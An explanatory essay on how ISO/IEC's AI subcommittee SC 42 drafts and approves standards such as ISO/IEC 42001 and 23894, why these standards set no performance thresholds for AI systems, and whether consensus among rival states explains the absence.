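# Consensus voting and the safety content of ISO/IEC standards on artificial intelligence

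## How an ISO/IEC standard on AI is drafted and approved

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are organisations in Geneva that publish technical standards for products, services and management. Companies can choose whether to follow these standards unless a law or contract requires them to. The members of both organisations are national bodies, one per country. ISO's members include ANSI for the United States, SAC for China and DIN for Germany. Since 2018 a joint committee of ISO and IEC, SC 42, has written their standards on artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, on how it should handle the risks. Neither sets a level of safety that an AI system must reach.

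One possible explanation is that the countries that set these standards compete over AI and can only agree on mild ones. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on how much agreement the procedure requires, and from whom.

### The committee

SC 42 is a subcommittee of Joint Technical Committee 1, or JTC 1, which dates from 1987. ISO lists JTC 1's field as information technology, and *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) describes the committee as the place for IT standards that apply across domains. A national body can join any committee as a P-member, which takes part actively and must vote, or as an O-member, which receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Rival states take part together, and the P-members that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo include the United States, China, Russia, India and a dozen European countries.

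JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a plenary in Vladivostok, and ISO gives 2017 as the creation date. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and the boards of ISO and IEC completed the ratification that May. JTC 1 asked the new committee to lead its work on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI applications. SC 42 therefore concentrates on horizontal standards, which apply to all sectors and uses. Where a sector already has its own committee, SC 42 can set up a joint working group with it, as it has for health informatics, functional safety and finance.

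The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 P-members, 16 O-members, six published standards and 22 under development. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), which runs to September 2025, lists 49 P-members, 26 O-members, 40 published documents and 61 active projects, 17 of them new since the previous plan. More than 800 experts take part, and about 250 people attend each plenary, half of them remotely.

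### Proposal and working draft

The 21st edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure. According to a circular that ISO (2026) sent its committees on 1 May, this edition replaces several overlapping rulebooks, including a supplement just for JTC 1, with effect from 5 October 2026. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 under the older rules, so not all the details below applied to it. The basic principles are older, though. The 2020 edition, from the year SC 42 took on that project, already required consensus for an international standard and excluded abstentions from every count.

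A project can begin as a preliminary work item, which lapses if it has not advanced within 24 months. It properly starts with a new proposal (NP), which can come from a national body, the committee's own secretariat, another committee, or an outside organisation with category A liaison status. For SC 42, these organisations include the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International. They cannot vote, but according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the OECD proposed one project now in the work programme. The proposer justifies the project on a standard form, nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or an outline.

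The P-members then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks, though the chair can shorten this to eight. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. A national body that votes no has to give a reason or its vote does not count, but the secretariat may not judge whether the reason is good. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the P-members that voted yes must also nominate experts to do the work.

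ISO/IEC 42001 took about a year to go from an advisory group to an approved project plan. The plenary record of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) shows that the committee set up an advisory group on an AI management-system standard in Tokyo in October 2019. In April 2020 it approved a justification study, an extra step required for proposals for management-system standards. In October 2020 it approved the project plan and assigned the work to Working Group 1, which handles foundational standards. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

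A working group writes the text. P-members and liaison organisations appoint its experts, and those appointed by P-members act in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their country. The group works by consensus, under a convenor who must also set national positions aside. It is unclear how fully experts and convenors manage this, since ISO/IEC also recommend that experts keep in close contact with the national body that appointed them and report to it on opinions in the group. The working draft stays with the group until its experts agree that it is ready for the whole committee. Until then, no country has taken a formal position on the wording, so no ballot records the provisions dropped at this stage.

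### Committee draft and consensus

The committee draft (CD) is the first text that the national bodies examine as national bodies. The secretariat sends it to all P-members and O-members for eight to 16 weeks, and they send back comments rather than votes. The secretariat compiles the comments and, in consultation with the chair and the project leader, proposes whether to discuss them at a meeting, circulate a revised CD, or move on to the next stage. To skip the meeting, it has to record what it did with each comment, and any two P-members who disagree with its plan can force a discussion.

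Most of the bargaining over content should happen at the committee draft (CD) stage, which can draw a large volume of comments. In October 2022 SC 42 set up a separate group to consider the logistics of resolving comments on its drafts. The resulting file, the disposition of comments, is the best record of what each country wanted. Since October 2026 the chair has been able to skip the CD stage, in cooperation with the secretariat and the project leader or convenor. Before that, the committee had to decide. The chair is not supposed to skip the stage where doing so could compromise consensus or quality, but whenever it is skipped, the record lacks one round of national comments.

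Drafts circulate until the P-members reach consensus. The official definition, from an older ISO/IEC guide, is "general agreement" without "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from "any important part" of the interests concerned. Consensus also involves participants trying to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that it "need not imply unanimity".

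No list defines whose opposition counts as "important", and the committee's leadership decides case by case. To count as sustained, an objection must come up at a minuted meeting, persist, and be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve it, but does not have to succeed. ISO/IEC state explicitly that sustained opposition is not a veto and that the chair can register it and proceed. The objector can appeal. If the chair is in real doubt, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may decide whether the draft goes forward.

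Consensus in this sense is therefore a judgement by officers about the state of a discussion. It is much weaker than consensus in the everyday sense, under which a single unhappy country could block a text. It may still be demanding in practice, because a chair who wants people to use the standard has good reason to keep a large country's support, and the definition does not prevent the committee from softening a clause to do so.

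### The votes on the DIS and the FDIS

Once the chair finds consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard, or DIS, and the notion of sustained opposition no longer applies. From here on the rules are arithmetical. All national bodies may vote on the DIS, including O-members and countries outside the committee, and they have 12 weeks to do it. Each country has one vote. The draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

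- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and others together, are negative.

Both calculations exclude abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. Suppose that in a committee of 49 P-members, 30 vote yes, eight vote no with technical comments, two vote no without them, and nine abstain. Only 38 of these votes count, and 30 out of 38 is 79 per cent. Suppose also that 12 other countries vote, ten in favour and two against with technical comments. Ten of the 50 counted votes are then negative, or 20 per cent, so the draft passes even though fewer than two-thirds of the committee's P-members voted for it. A P-member that abstains has still fulfilled its duty to vote, while one that fails to vote risks demotion to O-member.

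A national body that finds the draft unacceptable must vote no and give technical reasons. One that accepts the draft but wants improvements can vote yes and attach comments, but it cannot make its vote conditional on the committee adopting them. The working group reviews the comments and revises the text where needed. The committee's secretariat then writes a report with the voting result, every comment and its observations on each, which the central office of ISO or IEC circulates to the national bodies. A country that lost the vote therefore still gets an answer to its technical objections, and sometimes a change in the text.

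If the draft passes the DIS vote and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but the group wants technical changes, the revised text usually becomes a final draft international standard (FDIS), although the chair can put it through another DIS vote instead. If it fails, the chair can send out a revised DIS or CD, or turn the draft into a less ambitious type of document. The committee can also cancel the project.

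All national bodies have six weeks to vote on the FDIS, and the same two conditions apply. Its technical content can no longer change, and comments are held until the next review of the standard. If the text is approved, ISO and IEC publish it within sixweeks; otherwise it returns to the committee.

A project is now cancelled automatically if it has not reached the FDIS stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from project approval to publication, so a project of that size would not have much slack. Under such a deadline, a committee will probably see a clause that keeps it arguing as a greater risk to the project than a vaguer clause that everyone can accept, whether the argument is between rival states or between engineers.

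ISO and IEC can also skip most of the drafting when an organisation offers a text it has already written. They can adopt that text as an international standard if it fills a recognised gap. This adoption process replaced the fast-track procedure and JTC 1's own equivalent in October 2026.

### Document types and verbal forms

The full procedure is for an International Standard. A committee can also publish lighter documents, and it needs less support to do so.

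A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a draft that failed to become an International Standard. It may contain binding provisions. It needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, with no separate limit on negative votes from all countries, and competing specifications on the same subject can exist side by side. A Technical Report is purely informative and needs only a simple majority. It may not contain requirements, recommendations or even permissions. (There is a fourth type, the Publicly Available Specification, for urgent market needs. It also needs a simple majority, and it expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into something else.)

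A subject can move from a weaker type of document to a stronger one. SC 42 first dealt with functional safety, which concerns systems that have to work correctly to prevent accidents, in a Technical Report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. A joint working group is now preparing a series of Technical Specifications, numbered 22440, and SC 42 mentions in its plans a possible later move to an International Standard. An informative document can therefore be a first step in a field where the experts do not yet know what to require, rather than a sign that somebody blocked a stronger one.

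The type of document sets an upper limit on how binding it can be, but for the actual content one has to look at the verbs. Part 2 of the Directives, which covers drafting, reserves particular words for particular purposes:

- "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet;
- "should" marks a recommendation;
- "may" marks a permission;
- "can" marks a possibility or a capability, and asks nothing of anybody.

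An International Standard does not have to contain requirements for its users. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, offers guidance, although it went through the same procedure as standards that set requirements. A committee can turn a requirement into a recommendation between drafts by changing a single word, from "shall" to "should".

### Four kinds of content

Even a strict "shall" can apply to very different things. This is easier to see with bicycle helmets than with AI, because everyone knows what a helmet is for. The sentences in the table are invented, but helmet standards do rely on drop tests like these.

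| Kind of content | Sentence in an imagined helmet standard | What a checker examines |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system | The manufacturer shall put a named manager in charge of helmet safety and shall review its safety policy every year. | The firm's policies, roles and minutes |
| Process | The manufacturer shall identify foreseeable types of crash and assess each new model against them before sale. | Records of the assessment |
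| Test-method | The laboratory shall fit the helmet to a dummy head, drop it onto a flat steel anvil at 5.4 metres per second and record the peak acceleration. | How the laboratory ran the test |
| Performance | The peak acceleration shall not exceed 250 times the acceleration of gravity. | The helmet |

All four sentences are requirements that a firm can break, but only the limit on peak acceleration rules out a bad helmet. A manufacturer could appoint the manager, hold the annual review, carefully assess every type of crash and still sell a helmet that does little to protect the rider's head, if nothing required it to act on its findings. The drop test alone would not prevent this, because it produces a measurement but sets no limit. It would still let buyers compare helmets and give a regulator a measurement to set a limit on.

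The limit is meaningless without a test. "The helmet shall protect the head" is worded like a performance requirement, but it specifies no test, so two honest laboratories could disagree about whether a given helmet meets it. Even with a test, one helmet passing in a laboratory is weak evidence about the ten-thousandth off the production line, which is a fair argument for having management and process rules as well. Management-system standards are strictly a kind of process standard, but they are worth treating separately because they concern how a whole organisation runs itself, while other process standards can prescribe specific engineering steps.

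A performance requirement for an AI system might set a maximum rate at which it gives dangerous instructions under specified attacks, or a maximum error rate on a specified medical task. Someone has to choose the attacks, the task and the limit. A committee may leave out the limit because its members cannot agree on one, or because no test is yet good enough to base one on, and the published text would look the same in either case.

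## What ISO/IEC 42001, 23894 and the other AI standards require

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a sole trader to a defence contractor. Its text, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), has ten clauses and four annexes. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. To claim conformity, an organisation must meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. It then selects from 38 controls in Annex A. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy or a test. India adopted the standard unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024).

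### The common text

Much of the wording in clauses 4 to 10 comes from the Harmonized Structure, ISO's template for all its management-system standards, rather than from SC 42. The template fixes the clause numbers, the titles, the basic definitions and a common core text, so an organisation that already runs a quality or information-security system can add AI to it without starting again. Under ISO/IEC (2021), a committee may insert paragraphs, bullet points or whole subclauses about its own subject, as long as they do not undermine the common text. It must justify any change to the common text, or deletion from it, in a report. Drafts show the common text in blue and the committee's additions in black, but the published standard does not keep the colours.

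Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 combines text from a shared template with requirements added by SC 42. The template, *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (ISO, 2023), requires an organisation to determine the issues that affect its ability to achieve the intended results of its "XXX management system", and each committee replaces XXX with its subject, in this case "AI". The next sentence in both texts requires the organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. This requirement is not specific to AI. ISO's members had signed a declaration on climate in 2021, and in March 2023 ISO put the sentence to a vote for inclusion in all its management-system standards. SC 42 added two sentences of requirements to the clause, which oblige the organisation to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and to determine its role in relation to them, for example as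 a developer or a customer.

Under the 2021 edition, a management-system standard "shall not include" test methods or "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for the products and services of the organisation that uses it. ISO and IEC issued that edition while SC 42 was drafting 42001, so even if every national body had wanted a maximum error rate in the standard, the committee could not have included one unless ISO had made an exception. The lack of a limit in 42001 is therefore, taken alone, weak evidence that rival states could not agree on one. This leaves open why the committee gave priority to this type of document, and whether any of its other documents sets limits.

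### Clauses 4 to 10

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What is specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify relevant issues and interested parties, and set the boundaries of the management system | Consider the purpose of its AI systems and its own role |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt a policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities | Little beyond the word "AI" |
| 6. Planning | Address risks and opportunities, set objectives and plan changes | AI risk criteria, risk assessment and treatment, and impact assessment |
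| 7. Support | Ensure competence, awareness, communication and records | Little beyond the word "AI" |
| 8. Operation | Run and control the planned processes | Carry out the assessments from clause 6 and repeat them |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure, audit itself and report to top management | Little beyond the word "AI" |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements, and their causes | Little beyond the word "AI" |

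Most of the AI content in ISO/IEC 42001 is in clause 6. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses its risks, including their potential consequences for individuals and societies, and compares the results with its criteria. For the risks that need treatment, it chooses controls and writes a plan. Designated managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The standard also requires that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results".

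The organisation must also run an impact assessment to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people, taking into account the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. It may share the result with outsiders but does not have to.

A company that has never thought about how people might misuse its chatbot does not meet these obligations. But clause 6 does not stop a company from accepting a large risk if its own criteria allow it and a manager signs off. The main outside constraint is that the AI policy must commit the company to meeting "applicable requirements", including those in law and contracts.

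The later clauses give the organisation similar discretion. Clause 9 lets it decide what to measure, how, and when. Davies, a data protection officer, points to this freedom in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* and calls the standard "light on detail". Davies expects this to suit organisations that already have their own framework and to disappoint those that want a complete template. Clause 8 requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls work and to consider corrective action if they do not achieve the intended results. If its treatment of a risk proves ineffective, it must review the treatment and update its plan, but it decides how to evaluate effectiveness.

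Clause 10 is stricter. When a nonconformity occurs, the organisation must deal with the consequences, look for the cause and carry out any action needed. But a nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, so it is debatable whether clause 10 applies when an AI system injures someone while working within all its specifications. An auditor could argue that it does, because the definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied", and most people expect a product not to injure them.

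Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists safety as one of 11 objectives that an organisation might have for its AI, along with accountability, transparency and others. The annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements, and the organisation decides which objectives are relevant to it.

### The 38 controls

Annex A groups the controls under nine headings. Nine controls cover the life cycle of an AI system, from specification to event logs. Five cover data, and five cover the resources that go into a system. The rest cover impact assessment, information for users and other parties, policies, responsible use, suppliers and customers, and internal roles.

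Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something, such as its data resources, its criteria for preparing data or a plan for telling users about incidents. Some controls have more practical effect. The organisation must keep event logs at least while the system is in use, and give outsiders a way to report harm. It must also ensure that its data meet its data-quality requirements and that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment, but it writes both sets of requirements itself, and none of the 38 controls contains a number.

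An organisation does not have to use them all. It compares the controls that it considers necessary with the list in Annex A, to check that it has not overlooked any, and records the outcome in a statement of applicability. This document contains the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A valid reason for leaving a control out is that the risk assessment did not show a need for it, or that no outside rule requires it. A firm that buys a finished chatbot and develops nothing could reasonably exclude the controls on design and development. An organisation can also design controls of its own. (ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, uses the same device, so auditors know it well.)

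An organisation therefore has to justify leaving a control out, and an auditor can reject a justification that contradicts the risk assessment. But the organisation writes both documents, so if it has consistently underrated a risk, the two will not contradict each other.

Annex B gives guidance on each control. It repeats the controls with "should" where Annex A has "shall", except for the one on data preparation, which keeps its "shall", presumably by mistake. The guidance is often quite specific, covering deliberately corrupted training data, stolen models and the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data change. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, however, organisations do not have to justify leaving any of it out. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, notes that the life-cycle controls place requirements on the process but leave many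 details undefined, and that standards become more prescriptive as their field becomes more specialised.

### What an auditor can and cannot fail

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation, which roughly mean checking that a system meets its specification and is suitable for its intended use. The organisation must define and document measures for both and specify criteria for their use.

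Suppose a company sells a tool that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It tests the tool on 1,000 images, 100 of which show pneumonia. The tool flags 120 images and is right about 90 of them, so there are 30 false alarms and ten missed cases. The company has chosen to judge the tool by its F1 score, a common measure that combines false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses) = 180 / (180 + 30 + 10) ≈ 0.82

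The company's own threshold for release is 0.80, so the tool passes. An auditor who checks the company against ISO/IEC 42001 could find a nonconformity if:

- the company had no written test measures, or no criteria for using them;
- it had released the tool with a score of 0.75 despite its threshold, and had no record of why;
- it had excluded the control because the tool was "low risk", although its own risk assessment rates a missed pneumonia as severe.

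ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum threshold, so the auditor could not fail the company for setting the threshold too low at 0.80. A threshold of 0.60 would not breach the control either. The auditor could ask how the company chose the figure, but could object to it only if it conflicted with the company's risk criteria, a contract or medical-device law.

The company also chooses the measure. A second tool might flag 96 images, 80 of them correctly, with 16 false alarms and 20 misses. Its F1 score is also 0.82, but it misses twice as many patients, a difference that would probably matter a great deal to a hospital. Annex B uses the F1 score as an example. An organisation can decide that the measure is appropriate, given the impact of each type of error, and then set the value it expects the system to meet. In setting acceptable values, it should consider, for instance, expert recommendations and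 how well existing methods without AI perform. A conscientious company that followed this sensible advice would end up with a defensible threshold, but a careless one could set a poor threshold and still conform.

If a system does not meet its criteria, the guidance recommends that the organisation "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", but does not rule out release.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and the meaning of risk

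ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk in more detail but sets no requirements, so an auditor could not certify anyone against it. iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a distributor's catalogue of the committee's documents, describes the standard as guidance that any organisation can customise.

ISO/IEC 23894 is a companion to ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on managing risk of any sort, and has the same three main parts, which are principles, an organisational framework, and a process. In the process, an organisation defines the context and its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, monitoring and recording throughout. ISO/IEC 23894 refers the reader back to ISO 31000 at each step and adds remarks on AI where the committee thought them necessary. Its annexes contain most of the new material, including common objectives for AI, sources of risk, and a map of risk management onto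 the life cycle of an AI system. The method will be familiar to anyone who knows ISO 31000, and much of it would apply equally well outside AI.

It also adopts ISO 31000's definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives". (ISO/IEC 42001 uses the Harmonized Structure's definition, which is only "effect of uncertainty".) An effect can be positive or negative, so the possibility that the X-ray tool might work unexpectedly well on children also counts as a risk.

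Safety engineers generally use a narrower definition, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That definition covers an injury to a patient whatever the manufacturer's aims are. Because the broader definition ties risk to objectives that the organisation sets, a company could in principle analyse the uncertainty around its revenue very thoroughly and say little about patients.

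The standards' definition of risk probably has little effect on which harms a serious company looks at, because ISO/IEC 23894 also covers impacts on individuals and societies, and 42001 makes assessing those impacts compulsory. A note in 42001 also allows an organisation to use the Guide 51 definition where its sector does. The main effect of the standards' own definition is that each company judges harms against its own objectives and criteria, so two companies can assess the same system competently and reach opposite conclusions about whether to sell it.

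### The rest of the catalogue

These two standards are a small part of what SC 42 produces. In June 2026, ISO listed 43 published documents under the committee's direct responsibility, 49 in progress and one withdrawn. The published documents are 22 International Standards, seven Technical Specifications and 14 Technical Reports. The table sorts them by their titles and scope statements. Technical Reports have their own row because they cannot contain requirements.

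| Kind of content | Published | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management and governance of organisations | 5 | 42001; 42006, for bodies that certify against 42001; 38507, for boards of directors |
| Processes and practices | 11 | 23894; 42005, on impact assessment; 5338, on life-cycle processes |
| Measurement and testing | 6 | TS 4213, on classifiers; 24029-2, on neural networks; 5259-2, on data quality |
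| Vocabulary, frameworks and architectures | 7 | 22989, on terminology; 12792, a taxonomy for transparency |
| Technical Reports | 14 | TR 24028, on trustworthiness; TR 5469, on functional safety |
| Performance requirements for AI systems | 0 | |

Some documents could go in a different row. TS 8200, for instance, covers keeping automated systems controllable and includes approaches to checking this, so it could count under testing. The zero is more certain, because no title or scope statement mentions a level that an AI system must reach, and a committee that had agreed on one would probably have mentioned it in the scope. TR 24028 expressly puts the specification of levels of trustworthiness "out of the scope", according to iTeh.

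The catalogue is therefore "generic" in the sense that SC 42 has published no limits, but the word is misleading because SC 42 has published more than advice on management. The balance is also shifting towards measurement and testing. Excluding Technical Reports, 11 of the 49 documents in progress concern measurement, testing or the evaluation of quality, compared with six of the 43 published. Three of the 11 are new editions of existing documents.

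### Methods without pass levels

The table below covers the documents that come closest to having testable safety content. It gives each document's stage as of the June 2026 list, and some drafts will have advanced since.

| Document | Subject | Pass level or method | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Method | Published, under revision |
| 4213 (new edition) | The same, plus regression, clustering and recommendation | Method, judging by the title | DIS registered |
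| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | Overview of existing methods | Published |
| 24029-2 | Robustness: formal methods | Method | Published |
| 24029-3 | Robustness: statistical methods | Method, judging by the title | DIS vote closed |
| 23282 | Accuracy of language systems | Method, judging by the title | CD comment period closed |
| TS 42119-2 | Testing of AI systems | Requirements and guidance for testers, no pass level | Published |
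| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Guidance on methods | Registered for final vote |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Not yet clear | Project registered |
| TS 42119-8 | Systems that turn text prompts into text | Quality assessment; any pass level not yet clear | Project registered |
| TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Functional safety | Part 1 has requirements; any pass level not yet clear | CD comment period closed |

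TS 4213 standardises how to measure the performance of a classifier, a system that sorts things into categories, as the X-ray tool does. Two vendors can both advertise "95 per cent accuracy" and mean different things by it, or have tested on images that differ greatly in difficulty. A common method makes their figures easier to compare. The new edition will be a full International Standard rather than a Technical Specification, so the committee apparently considers the subject more mature.

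The 24029 series deals with robustness, the ability of a system to keep performing when its inputs change. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove a property mathematically instead of testing examples of it. A typical property for an image classifier f and an image x is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that lies within a distance ε of x

A proof of this covers every possible small change to the image, including changes no tester would have thought of. But somebody has to choose the images and ε, and even a fragile network will pass if ε is small enough. The iTeh catalogue describes Part 2 as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing such proofs, so whoever uses it has to choose ε.

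Part 3 will cover statistical methods, which generally estimate a failure rate from a sample. If a tester tries 300 random variations of an image and none changes the answer, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. Whether 1 per cent is acceptable depends on whether the system is sorting photos or steering a car. A standard for all sectors cannot easily set one limit for every system, though it could in theory set different limits for different classes of use.

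SC 42 is preparing ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, in a joint working group with ISO's committee on language and terminology. SC 42 already mentions a second edition in its plan, along with possible further work on robustness and bias in language systems, so the field seems to be changing faster than SC 42 can write standards.

### Testing, red teaming and MLCommons

The 42119 series covers the testing of AI more generally. Part 2 builds on the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards and sets out how testers should use a system's risks to choose test techniques. It contains requirements, but they apply to the testers. The scope of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, is guidance on analysing systems by formal methods, simulation and evaluation.

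Part 7 could be the most relevant to the safety of recent AI systems because it covers red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find out whether they can make it do harm. It could specify who attacks, for how long, with what access, and how to count successful attacks. It would only be a test method unless it also limited how many attacks may succeed. So far, Part 7 and Part 8, which covers systems that answer text prompts with text, are little more than registered projects.

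SC 42 has outside help with this work. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium that develops benchmarks for AI, is contributing to Part 8 and to ISO/IEC 42003, a future guide to implementing 42001. It has a benchmark for safety, AILuminate, as well as a better-known one for computing performance, MLPerf. ISO list the consortium among the committee's category A liaisons, which have no vote. According to MLCommons, parts 2 and 3 of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. (It also described Part 3 as having reached the publication stage, but ISO still had it as a draft in June 2026.)

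An example in a standard does not require anyone to run the benchmark, let alone reach a particular score. MLCommons does not seem to be mainly seeking such a requirement. It contrasts traditional testing, which works as a gate at the end of development, with benchmarking as continuous feedback throughout a system's life, and it wants ISO/IEC 42003 to reflect the second approach. Continuous feedback helps developers improve a system, but a regulator or customer would need a gate in order to refuse one.

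### Functional safety

The most likely exception to the pattern is the TS 22440 series, whose Part 1 is titled "Requirements". SC 42 is writing the series with IEC subcommittee 65A, which is responsible for IEC 61508, the basic standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. IEC 61508 does set numerical targets. It sorts safety functions into four levels by how often they may fail dangerously, and at the strictest level a function in continuous use must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

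It is hard to show that a neural network meets a target like this. No one can test for long enough, and the methods for estimating a relay's failure rate do not apply. The earlier Technical Report, TR 5469, covers three cases: AI performs a safety function itself, a conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, or engineers use AI to design a safety function. In the second case, a manufacturer can often meet the target without measuring the AI. If a robot arm stops whenever a light curtain detects a person, safety depends on the reliability of the curtain and the brake.

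Part 1 of TS 22440 may hold AI components to the failure rates in IEC 61508, or it may only prescribe steps for arguing that they are safe enough. The working group planned a joint ballot of SC 42, subcommittee 65A and JTC 21, the European standards bodies' committee on AI. If Part 1 applies numerical targets to AI components, it will be the first SC 42 document that an AI system can fail because of how it performs.

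## The case that consensus among rival states weakens safety content

SC 42 has 49 participating countries and has published 43 documents, but none of the documents sets a threshold that an AI system must meet to pass. An obvious explanation is that the countries could not agree on one. The argument is that a draft needs broad support to become a standard, and countries that compete over AI either want different levels of safety or distrust each other's proposals. By this account, demanding clauses lose support, and the standard keeps clauses that no country strongly opposes, such as a requirement for an annual management review.

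Few people have made this argument in full about SC 42. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, comes close to implying it. For the most advanced AI, Fort suggests that safety thresholds suit a "like-minded" group made up of the United States, nine of its partners and the European Union, which all signed a declaration on AI in Seoul in 2024. For a group that includes both the United States and China, Fort recommends process and management standards, for example on how to respond to incidents. For a committee as broad as SC 42, Fort mainly recommends standards on terminology and interfaces.

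Fort does not claim that any country removed a threshold from an SC 42 draft, and criticises the committee mostly for being slow and lacking technical expertise. But Fort's division of labour only makes sense if rivals find thresholds harder to agree on than procedures. It matches the committee's output only loosely, since under it SC 42 is not an especially good place to write a management-system standard either.

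### Disagreement, blocking and anticipation

Rival states could weaken a text by three routes:

- disagreement: countries sincerely want different levels of safety, and the text settles towards the lower end;
- blocking: a country opposes a clause because it would help a rival, whatever it thinks of the level of safety;
- anticipation: drafters leave a clause out because they expect a rival to oppose it.

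Most writing on AI standards concerns disagreement. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts, using fairness in language models as their case. One interviewee said that standards bodies tend to define a "proper procedure" without resolving the underlying ethical question. Others doubted that an international standard for fairness was possible, because values and equality laws differ. The United States, for instance, has a four-fifths rule, which treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. One participant said that a company would break the law in the United Kingdom by following a standard based on this rule.

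That example shows why a number can be harder to agree on than a procedure, but it illustrates rivalry poorly because the two countries are close allies. Roberts and Ziosi also think bodies like ISO should concentrate on process and management standards and leave detailed technical specifications to faster organisations, so they do not regard the focus on procedure as a failure.

Safety in the narrow sense may be easier to agree on than fairness, but probably not by as much as one would hope. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), Hadrien Pouget points out that countries can differ even on their visions of physical health and safety. Pouget also says a committee can list several possible metrics instead of choosing one and setting a threshold. The example is a planned European document with only "example metrics", though neither the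 United States nor China has a vote on European standards.

A country may have a commercial reason to block a draft standard even when it agrees with the draft's safety requirements. Suppose a draft limits how often attacks on a chatbot may succeed, and measures this with a benchmark that a consortium in one country built. Companies there have trained against the benchmark for two years. A rival country might accept the limit and still vote against the draft, because its own companies would start at a disadvantage.

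Several authors think states have begun to reason this way. Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, found that China, the United States, the European Union and four other countries had published standardisation strategies for AI, and described them as serving political as well as economic goals. Gyan Tripathi, in a 2025 thesis, argues that governments use standards bodies as instruments of geopolitical influence. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that rivalry adds a new source of conflict, which can prolong the work and lead a committee to adopt a technically inferior standard.

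Mueller and Yoo call the evidence for this limited, and none of it comes from SC 42. Participants at various technical bodies reported that representatives of Chinese firms coordinated closely. In one leadership election at 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, representatives of Chinese companies reportedly had to record proof that they had voted for the preferred candidate. If true, this is a serious abuse, but it concerns who runs a committee rather than the content of its standards. An inferior standard is not necessarily less safe, and a state that influences the outcome does not necessarily push for weaker safety requirements.

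The effect of anticipated opposition is the hardest to observe. An expert in the working group who expects a rival's national body to fight a numerical limit may never propose it, and the other experts may never learn that it was a possibility. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Mélanie Gornet similarly describes standards bodies as "playing it safe" by staying at a high level to avoid making hard normative choices. In her account, however, they are avoiding the choices themselves rather than a rival's objection, and a committee of experts from a single country could do the same.

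Rivalry between states is only one source of conflict over AI standards. *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu et al., 2024) traces disputes over the right "bar" for these standards to competition between the United States and China, to companies that want their own practices or patents to become the standard, and to the many parties that want to protect their society or market.

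### The least ambitious programme

Political scientists developed the general argument while studying other subjects. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian scholar who studied fishing agreements in the north-east Atlantic, formulated the "law of the least ambitious program" in 1980. If an agreement needs the consent of every significant party, and the parties judge it only on its merits, it will include only the measures that the least enthusiastic party accepts.

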